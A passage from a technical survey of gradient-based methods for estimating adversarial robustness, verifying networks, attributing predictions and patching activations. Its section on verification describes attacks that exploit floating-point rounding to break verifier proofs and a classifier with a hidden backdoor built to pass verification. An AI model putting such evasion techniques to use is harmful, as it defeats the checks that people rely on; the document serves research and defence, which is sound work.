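On ImageNet, the first term made up less than 55% of the bound in the least robust networks and almost 85% in the most robust. The median size of x·G also rose from about 40% of the median score gap to nearly all of it. Etmann and colleagues conclude that the penalty strengthened the link between distance and alignment by making these networks behave more like the linear example. On MNIST, the biases hardly mattered until the median linearised distance reached about 2.4, when their share grew suddenly and the alignment levelled off.

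The decomposition shows where distance and alignment can differ, but it doesn't fully explain the missing correlation on ImageNet. The upper bounds it gives can be far above the actual distance when the image and the gradient are nearly orthogonal. It does show that the problem lies in the step from distance to alignment, which fails for individual images even where the linearised distance agrees well with the attack.

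### Using the steepest gradient nearby

The linearised distance is too long when the network is steeper on the way to the boundary than at the image. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed dividing by the steepest gradient near the image instead. Let L be the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖ within a radius R of the image. The gap g_j can't fall by more than L per unit of distance within that radius, so a step that stays inside it must be at least g_j(x)/L long to make class j win. With the true L, this is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance.

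In a follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), they derived a second bound from the gradient at the image and the greatest curvature nearby. If b is the length of that gradient and a is the largest norm of the Hessian within R, the gap stays positive for any step shorter than

(−b + √(b² + 2a·g_j(x))) / a

For the two functions above, with R = 1 and the exact maximum slope and curvature, the results are:

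| Score gap | True distance | Linearised distance | Bound from steepest slope | Bound from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(3x) | 1 | 33.6 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| x³ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Both bounds are below the true distance, as they should be, although the first is far too low for x³. But we can rely on them only because we know the maxima, and for an image classifier nobody can search the whole neighbourhood to find them.

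The CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates L from a sample. In their experiments, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image, kept the steepest gradient from each batch, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many random draws, suitably rescaled, can only approach one of three families of distributions. The researchers chose the reverse Weibull because it has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L. The sampling takes 512,000 gradients for each image and each target class, so this approximation also requires a lot of computation.

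In a statistical test, the distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all the images, but its upper end can still be wrong. If the network is very steep in a region so small that no random point lands there, the fit will look just as good and L will be too low.

Weng and colleagues compared the score with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Some of the average Euclidean distances were:

| Network | Target of the attack | CLEVER score | Attack distance |
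|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random class | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | Random class | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Random class | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| Bounded-ReLU network, MNIST | Random class | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR10 | Second most likely class | 0.599 | 0.262 |

In the last two rows, the average of the supposed lower bound is higher than the average of an upper bound, so the score must be wrong for at least some of those images. Even on Inception-v3, where the averages are in the right order, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues say the excess was fairly small. On the other two ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the attack distance for at most 4% of the images.

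### The objection from gradient masking

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

With c = 255, the step rounds each pixel value to 8 bits, which barely changes how the network works. But h is a staircase function, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Random points almost never land on a jump, so all the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

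The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The function then satisfies the theory, but the ramps can be so narrow that the sample will almost certainly miss them. He adds that computers produce similar step-shaped functions by accident. When a sigmoid unit is far out on the flat part of its curve, its gradient can round to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

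This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are too small, noisy or badly directed to help an attacker. Gradient-based attacks fail on such a network, which makes it look robust. Goodfellow argues that CLEVER was supposed to avoid this weakness of attacks but doesn't.

In their reply, Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a tool for designers who know how their own network works. They compute it from logits, which avoids the flat parts of the softmax, and they expect random sampling to escape small regions with bad gradients. For a rounding step, they run the real function forwards but treat it as the identity when computing gradients, arguing that its output h(x) is close to x.

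The test used a 121-layer DenseNet and 100 ImageNet images. With the second most likely class as the target, the plain network's average score was 0.142. Rounding colours to 3 bits lowered the score to 0.102 and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither transformation made the network look more robust than it was.

The reply's fix for the staircase function works only if the user knows the function is there, and Goodfellow had already said that a user who knows the cause can remove it. His complaint about silent failures still stands. The results on MNIST and CIFAR10 suggest that CLEVER can overestimate the distance even without a rounding layer.

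### Linearisation error as a warning sign

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for ways to detect gradient masking with little compute. He first identified masked networks using warning signs from earlier work, such as attacks without access to gradients doing better than attacks with it, or accuracy staying above zero under an attack with no size limit, which could turn every image a uniform grey. In one network trained with FGSM, accuracy rose from 77% to 88.5% when he doubled the size of the FGSM attack, but multi-step PGD reduced it to zero.

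He then measured several properties of the gradients, including the linearisation error. This is the difference between a first-order estimate of the predicted class's score and its actual value at a perturbed image, divided by the actual value. These are some of his results on CIFAR10, with perturbations of up to 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Linearisation error |
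|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0% | 3.85 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28 | 28.0% | 0% | 4.03 |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 11.28 |
| FGSM training at 8/255, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0% | 3.37 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 76.0% | 39.0% | 2.97 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.43 |

The masked networks have much larger errors than the PGD-trained one, but so do the ordinary, undefended networks. A large error therefore means only that the gradient at the image is a poor guide at this distance, not that the network is masked. A small error is more informative. For every network Gomes tested that had an error below 1, accuracy under FGSM was within 12.5 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

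Gomes prefers two other measures, which followed the difference between weak and strong attacks more closely. One is the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find, and the other is the cosine between successive PGD perturbations. These measures don't separate masked from ordinary networks either. The first cosine was about 0.07 for the network with catastrophic overfitting, 0.06 for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.72 for the PGD-trained network. All these measures are most useful for deciding which networks need a stronger attack.

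Masking can make the linearised distance too long or too short. A flat gradient makes it too long, as with tanh(3x). But in some of the masked networks that Gomes plotted, the loss rose steeply right next to the image and then fell again. The large gradient there could make the linearised distance too short, so that the network seems less robust than it is.

### Bracketing the true distance

Once someone has run the network on an adversarial example and seen the prediction change, the length of the perturbation is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary. This holds however the example was found, even if the gradients were poor, so it makes sense to run several attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation. Wang and colleagues did this with PGD, an adaptive version of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

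A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within a given radius. Programs that look for such proofs are called verifiers. A complete verifier will, given enough time, either prove the claim or produce a counterexample. One of them is MIPVerify, from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It turns the question into an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU neuron with input a, output y and known limits l < 0 < u on its input, the constraints are

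y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ uz, y ≤ a − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1

The constraints force y to equal a if z is 1 and to equal 0 if z is 0. The solver then finds the smallest score gap within the allowed radius. If that gap is positive, the network is robust there. If not, the point with the smallest gap is an adversarial example. But every neuron that might be on or off adds another z, which can double the number of combinations.

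Incomplete verifiers save time by working with a region larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. The simplest method passes an interval through each layer. It doesn't account for how quantities depend on each other, so for x between 0 and 1 it places x − x between −1 and 1. If the enlarged region contains no wrong answer, the proof is valid, but a network may still be robust when the method fails to prove it. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, could certify 29 of 32 MNIST images that MIPVerify had certified.

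Repeating the verification at different radii gives a lower bound on the distance, which is the largest radius with a proof. The length of the shortest adversarial perturbation found is an upper bound. Suppose the largest proven radius is 0.4 and the shortest perturbation has length 0.6. A linearised distance of 0.5 is then wrong by at most 0.1, one of 0.7 is too long, and one of 0.3 is too short. Both bounds have to use the same measure of length. A proof for changes of up to ε in every pixel value also covers all changes of Euclidean length ε, but it may give a very loose bound on the Euclidean distance.

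The bracket is often wide for large networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* describes verifying a network with over 100,000 units, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that robustness verifiers can now handle more than a million neurons. But even a complete verifier leaves some images unresolved when it has a time limit. A researcher can still bracket a sample of images on a smaller network of the same kind and use the results to calibrate the linearised distance, though the calibration may not carry over to the larger network.

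### Proofs that rounding can break

Most verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers and round after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a proof. Their attack on MIPVerify has three steps:

1. Darken an image gradually until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
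2. Use the verifier to find the point within the allowed radius where the score gap is smallest. The gap there is positive but tiny.
3. Add random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to that point and keep those that reduce the gap, until rounding errors make it negative.

They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10, with five implementations of the network's convolution layers. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The success rate depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR10, attempts succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, but for only 6 with another method.

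These failures are serious for anyone who relies on the proof for security, since an attacker can choose the image. They matter much less for measuring distances. Jia and Rinard had to move each image to the edge of what the verifier would certify, and then made only minute changes. On an ordinary test image, an error of this size would probably be negligible compared with the gap between attack and proof. Jia and Rinard warn, however, that the error can be much larger in networks with unusual properties, and that an attacker who supplies the network can build those properties in, as they did themselves to fool CROWN.

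Zombori and colleagues used such a network in 2021 to exploit numerical errors in the solver behind a verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) repeated that attack on newer verifiers. The attack still worked against three set-ups that use an optimisation solver, including MIPVerify, but not against those that only pass bounds through the layers.

The attack by Szász and colleagues works even if the verifier handles its own rounding perfectly. It relies on how the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order and precision of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They hid sums of this kind inside an MNIST classifier and used them to switch on a backdoor that changes the predictions. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another,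 run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate with a batch size of 1 and 98.11% with a batch size of 10.

Each of the ten verifier set-ups tested certified images on at least two networks with a backdoor. One of those networks was the hardest case, whose backdoor never switched on in the eight environments tried. It could still switch on if the additions were done in a different order, so the proof doesn't cover every way of running the network. These networks were deliberately built to fool verifiers, and the results don't suggest that verifiers are often wrong about networks trained without a backdoor.

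Jia and Rinard argue against allowing for numerical error by verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the margin. Exact arithmetic would work only if the deployed network used it too, and they knew of no deep learning library that did. A more practical option is for the verifier to round every bound outwards. The resulting proofs are valid if the verifier accounts for how the deployed network does its arithmetic, including the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues show that the proof can fail if that order is unknown or changes from run to run.

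Another solution is to change the network. If all activations are multiples of one fixed number and all weights are multiples of another, their exact products and sums lie on a known grid. If the grid is coarse enough, the network can remove the numerical error by rounding each computed result to the correct grid point. Jia and Rinard point out that researchers know less about training and verifying robust networks of this kind.

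Recent work tries to verify the floating-point computation directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* applies general software verification tools to the code that runs the network, with mixed results so far. One of its examples is SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit floating point. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for proofs that depend on a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, as the bound behind CLEVER does.

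## Explaining predictions with gradients, paths and local linear models

Researchers use gradients to estimate how far an input can move before the prediction changes, and also to explain which parts of the input the prediction depends on. They can compute attribution scores for input features, such as pixels or words, from the gradient at the input, from an average of gradients along a path, or from a linear model fitted to altered copies of the input.

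### The gradient at a single point

In a linear model, a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. Networks have no fixed coefficients, so the simplest attribution uses the gradient instead. It also needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any features, such as a black image. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

This is the first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if feature i alone went back to its baseline value. It is correct if the output is linear over that whole step.

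*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a network with one ReLU for which the gradient estimate fails. The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). Its output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the network's only feature gets a score of 0.

To check gradient scores, a researcher can change some features in a sample of inputs and compare the actual changes in output with the predicted ones. The changes to the features have to be as large as those the study is about. In this example, lowering x from 2 to 1.5 doesn't change the output, as the gradient predicts, and the error appears only once x falls below 1. To support claims about removing whole regions of an image, a researcher should remove whole regions in the check.

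### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the straight line from the baseline:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ over all features. Integrating this rate gives the total change, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that it lets us treat each score as a portion of the change in output.

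The definition doesn't assume that the network is linear, but in practice a computer averages the gradient at a limited number of points. The average is accurate if the gradient changes little from one point to the next or if the errors cancel. For min(x, 1) on the path from 0 to 2, taking the gradient at the right end of each step gives:

| Steps | Points with slope 1 | Score | True change minus score |
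|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 51 | 25 of 51 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

With one step, integrated gradients is the same as the plain gradient. With any odd number of steps m, the error is 1/m. Sundararajan and colleagues say the method works with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The same sum works for internal activations as well as input features.

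The last column is the completeness gap, the difference between the actual change in output and the sum of the scores. Measuring it takes only two extra forward passes, so there is little reason not to report it. A large gap means that the sum is inaccurate or the code is wrong. A small gap is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because errors in different features can cancel. For f = min(x₁, 1) − min(x₂, 1) on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 2), three steps give scores of 0.667 and −0.667. These add up to the true change of 0, so the gap is zero even though the exact scores are 1 and −1. Rerunning with 51 steps changes the scores to 0.980 and −0.980, which reveals the error. Comparisons between runs should therefore use individual scores, especially for images, which have thousands of features whose errors can offset each other.

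### Many ways to divide the same total

Even if every integral is exact, completeness fixes only the total. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrating along any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution. They illustrate the choice with f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1:

| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
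|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0 |
| Raise x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The completeness gap is zero in every row, so we can't use it to decide which division of credit is right. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the straight line and the average "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with equal values and interchangeable roles. The average over orders also has this property, but it needs far more computation and runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

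Experiments don't determine the correct attribution either. Setting x₁ or x₂ alone back to 0 lowers the output by 1. These effects add up to 2, but the output rose by only 1, so no attribution can match both effects and add up to the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms partly because they couldn't find an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or the effects of unnatural inputs.

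The baseline also affects the scores. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores 0, even if the network recognises an object by its dark parts. Repeating the calculation with another baseline shows how much a conclusion depends on the baseline.

### Fitting a linear model to altered copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients and works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for an image roughly as follows:

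1. Divide the image into patches, and record for each patch a 1 if it is visible and a 0 if it is greyed out.
2. Grey out random sets of patches to make altered copies, and run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
4. Select a small number of patches and fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the explanation.

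The method assumes that, for copies close to the original, the output is nearly a weighted sum of the visible patches. The kernel width decides what counts as close, and it can change the explanation a lot. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if two patches are both visible and 0 otherwise. If D² is the number of missing patches and the four possible copies occur equally often, a weighted fit with an intercept gives each patch a coefficient of 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)):

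| Kernel width σ | Coefficient of each patch | Weighted R² | Predicted drop without both patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The classifier's output drops by 1 whether one patch or both are removed. A narrow kernel accurately predicts the effect of removing one patch, and a wide kernel accurately predicts the effect of removing both, but no width gets both right. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear model reproduces. The fit with the highest R² makes the worst prediction for removing both patches, because its narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the copy with both removed.

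Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly nonlinear near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user, but they would measure it on the samples used to fit the model. This makes the explanation look better than it is when there are few samples per patch. Drawing a fresh batch of samples, applying the same weights and reporting the error on those samples fixes the problem.

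*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) describes LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The weights can make the noise worse. LIME picks the number of visible patches at random, so in an image with 50 patches about half the copies lose 25 or more. With σ = 1 on the scale of the table, 1,000 such copies carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones. Rerunning LIME with several random seeds shows how much the coefficients vary from sampling alone, and rerunning it with several kernel widths shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Both checks are still needed when the error on fresh samples is low.

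### When features move together

An explanation can also fit new data closely while using the wrong feature. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a classifier that looks only at whether x₂ is positive and an explanation that looks only at x₁. If the two features are perfectly correlated in the data, the explanation matches every prediction, including those on held-out data, but it fails when the features vary independently.

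As a remedy, Lakkaraju and colleagues choose the explanation with the smallest worst-case error over a set of small shifts in the features. They prove that if this error is at most ε, the explanation also predicts the effect of changing a single feature to within 2ε on average. In their experiments, these explanations lost less accuracy than LIME's on data from other groups of people, and they fit the original data no worse. But the training method estimates the worst shift with a first-order Taylor approximation, so it needs its own check for linearity.

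Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that random perturbations that ignore how features depend on each other test the model mostly on unrealistic inputs, where its behaviour may be erratic. They propose measuring how well explanations made for points near a real data point predict the model's output at the real one. For methods that fit all their explanations to a single shared dataset, they found that the quality of the explanations carried over better to new data when neighbourhoods were wider, but each linear model then has to fit a larger region.

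Shapley values, another widely used attribution, require the same choice. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added, as in the last row of the min(x₁, x₂) table. Computing it requires the model's output when some features are absent. A common shortcut fills in the absent features with values from other data points, whether or not those points match the present features. The alternative is to average only over data points that match. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only if the features are independent.

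Suppose a model returns x₂, both features follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and the input is (1, 1). The shortcut gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Matching on the present features gives r/2 and 1 − r/2, so at a correlation of 0.8 the two methods differ by 0.4 for each feature. This difference is an error in the shortcut only if the aim is to describe what the features reveal about the prediction. If the aim is to find which inputs the model uses, 0 is the right score for x₁. A researcher who wants the matched version can test the shortcut by computing both on a few pairs of strongly correlated features.

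Such choices help explain why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend that researchers report their choices in every study.

### A bound that assumes linear attributions

Attributions can also be unstable. An attacker can sometimes change an image imperceptibly so that the predicted class stays the same but the attribution map looks completely different. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, try to limit how large such a change can be. Let g(x) be the vector of attributions and J its Jacobian at x. If g is linear for all perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε, then

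‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ξε

where ξ is the largest singular value of J, the greatest factor by which J can stretch a vector. For the plain gradient, J is the Hessian of the class score. In a ReLU network this Hessian is zero inside every linear region, so the formula would rule out any change at all. Wang and Kong therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, and the bound describes the smoothed network.

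Wang and Kong test the assumption in their appendix by measuring the remainder of the linear estimate for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. The values are between 0.07 and 0.09, which they call negligible because the average length of an attribution vector is 3.47. But the bound concerns the change in the attributions, so the remainder should be compared with that change. In their attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.1 per pixel value, the attributions moved by an average of 0.20 to 0.41, depending on the network. The remainder could be from a sixth to almost half of that, though this comparison is rough because the two measurements may involve different networks and perturbations.

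Wang and Kong also ran more than 10 million attacks. With a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, up to 6.2% of the attacked attributions fell outside the bound, depending on the network and dataset. They take these low percentages as support for linearity, but a bound can be wrong by a large factor without an attack exceeding it. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average bound was 0.253, while attacks moved the attributions by only 0.039 on average. These Euclidean tests used PGD, an attack usually meant to change the prediction. Wang and Kong used an attack aimed at the attributions only in the tests that limited the change to each pixel value, where their bound was looser and no attack exceeded it. They also averaged the distance over 20 attacks on each image, although a worst-case bound should be compared with the maximum.

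For cases where linearity fails, they measure the actual change in the direction that J stretches most and multiply the bound by a correction factor if the change exceeds ξε. All the attacked attributions fell within the corrected bound. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the correction raised the average bound from 0.159 to 0.522, so the linear estimate was far too low for at least some images. The correction is based on only one direction, which is guaranteed to be the worst only if the attributions are linear.

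Without proof of linearity, ξε is only an estimate of a bound. Goodfellow made the same objection to CLEVER. The appendix doesn't measure the remainder for plain gradients or gradients multiplied by the input, or for any dataset other than CIFAR-10. A better test would search many directions for the largest actual change and compare the remainder with the change J predicts.

### How much data an outside auditor needs

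All these checks require running the model on inputs the researcher chooses. Someone who receives an explanation from a bank or an employer usually can't do that. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, with the classifier's decision and the explanation for each. An explanation here consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should agree with the real one inside that region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations disagree too often with the real classifier.

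The difficulty depends on λ, the share of the data that falls in the smallest region. To test an explanation, the auditor needs several other cases from the explanation's region, and these are rare if λ is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs an amount of data that grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With less, any auditor fails at least a third of the time on some classifier and set of explanations. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with data proportional to 1/λ, so the requirement can't be much higher.

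They argue that the regions are often tiny when there are many features. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation in d dimensions either misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With only 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion. They also claim that the regions are extremely small for real images, but they give only an informal argument and didn't measure them.

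An auditor with access to the model can avoid this problem by generating new points inside the region, as the fresh-sample check for LIME does. These points may not resemble real cases, though, so an explanation that agrees with the model on them may still disagree with it on the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can match the classifier and still mislead in other ways. Their results don't cover Shapley values, which have no clear region.

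### Matching the network but missing the data

A linear model that imitates a network closely may still be a poor guide to the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the linearity score of a network as the R² between its outputs and those of the best linear imitation, or surrogate. Unlike a LIME explanation, this surrogate has to fit the whole dataset. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network had a linearity score of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the R² values were:

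| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The network's advantage over the ordinary linear model is only 0.09, so it could come almost entirely from the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate misses. A high linearity score therefore doesn't mean the surrogate captures what makes the network more accurate.

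The surrogate's result of 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data used to score them, the shortfall of 0.11 would have to come from a linear pattern in the network's errors. Correcting that pattern would raise the network's R² to about 0.98, which seems implausible. Some of the shortfall probably comes from how the surrogate was trained or from differences between training and test data.

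In a test on California house prices that avoids the comparison with an ordinary linear model, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of incomes. In that range, the network's linearity score was about 0.65 and the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network did. In the top 10% of incomes, the linearity score was almost the same, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network. The network's error had risen sharply there, and the linearity score did not reflect this because it doesn't use the actual prices.

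## Estimating the effect of internal components from one gradient

To find which parts of a network turn pixels or words into an answer, researchers change activations inside the network and measure how the output responds. Attribution scores for the pixels or words don't identify these parts. A large model has too many activations to test one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient and test only the activations with the largest estimated effects.

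### Patching one activation, or all of them at once

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. In one experiment, Kramár and colleagues prompted a model for the country Barcelona is in (the clean prompt) and took the replacement values from a corresponding prompt about Beijing. They based the score on the probability of "Spain".

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. A component can be a single neuron, the output of an attention head, or one of the head's query, key or value vectors, and each counts separately at every token position. Even at a thousand forward passes per second, patching all 2.7 billion neuron activations on one long Chinchilla prompt would take a month.

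Write M for the score as a function of one activation a, and δ for the difference between the replacement value and the clean one. Activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and attribution patching estimates it by

Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ

One backward pass gives every gradient, and one forward pass on each prompt gives every δ. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly all the way from one prompt's activation to the other's.

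Studies usually average effects over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues average the true effects and then take the absolute value, but they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative estimates can't cancel. If a component raises the score by 1 on half the prompt pairs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its true average effect is 0 but its average estimate is 1, even if the estimate for each pair is exact. A check of the linear approximation has to average both quantities in the same way.

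### A weak match that still found circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges, the connections through which an attention head or a block of neurons passes its output to a later one. The method ranks all edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top k as the circuit for a task.

They tested it on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Greater-Than, it must complete a date range with a later year. In the third task, it completes docstrings, which describe functions in Python code. For every k, they compared the share of the known circuit's edges that the method recovered with the share of other edges it wrongly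 included. On two of the three tasks, the method did better overall than ACDC, an earlier method that removes edges one at a time by activation patching.

Syed and colleagues then compared the attribution patching estimates with the results of activation patching on the docstring task, where the model was small enough for them to patch every edge. R² was only 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They take the slope to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

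That reading is doubtful, because the slope mostly reflects the weak correlation. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The ratio here is 1.02, so the true effects vary about as much as the estimates do. If the axes were swapped, the slope would be 0.51, and the same reasoning would suggest that the estimates are half as large as they should be.

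The evidence that the gradient overestimates effects is better for a few outlying edges. Syed and colleagues plotted the score as they gradually moved each of these edges from its clean value to its corrupted value. The curves were concave, so a tangent at the clean end overestimated the true change.

The method could still find circuits because the benchmark didn't require accurate effect sizes. To recover a circuit, it only has to rank the circuit's edges above the others, and most edges have little effect by any measure. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates larger than 0.25 in absolute value. The benchmark also compared the results with circuits that people had found, not with patching effects, so an estimate could differ from the activation patching result without lowering the score. Syed and colleagues admit that the human-found circuits are imperfect. They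 recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results on the docstring task.

### Scores with no slope

Some metrics don't work with attribution patching, whatever the network does. ACDC's developers recommended measuring a patch's effect by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched and clean models' predictions. This divergence is zero for the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum. Syed and colleagues point out that the gradient there is exactly zero, which makes every estimate zero. They used task-specific metrics instead, such as the difference between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer.

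A training loss close to its minimum can cause almost the same problem. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a 104,448-parameter transformer to track nested brackets, using five random seeds. He replaced each component's activation with its average over the data, measured the change in loss, and compared that change with the gradient estimate. The correlations for the five seeds were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585, so for three seeds the estimates tended to be lower where the measured changes were higher.

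However, each correlation uses only ten components, so it has to reach about 0.63 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Only one of the five does, and just barely. The results are good evidence that the estimates were useless here, but weak evidence that they were systematically reversed.

McCann's explanation is that the gradient is small and noisy near a converged minimum, so curvature dominates. But training minimises the loss with respect to the weights, so convergence alone doesn't make the gradient with respect to the activations small. That gradient is small when the network gives the right answer with near certainty, because the output is then on the flat part of the softmax, as in the logistic example. The loss is close to zero there and barely responds to any small change.

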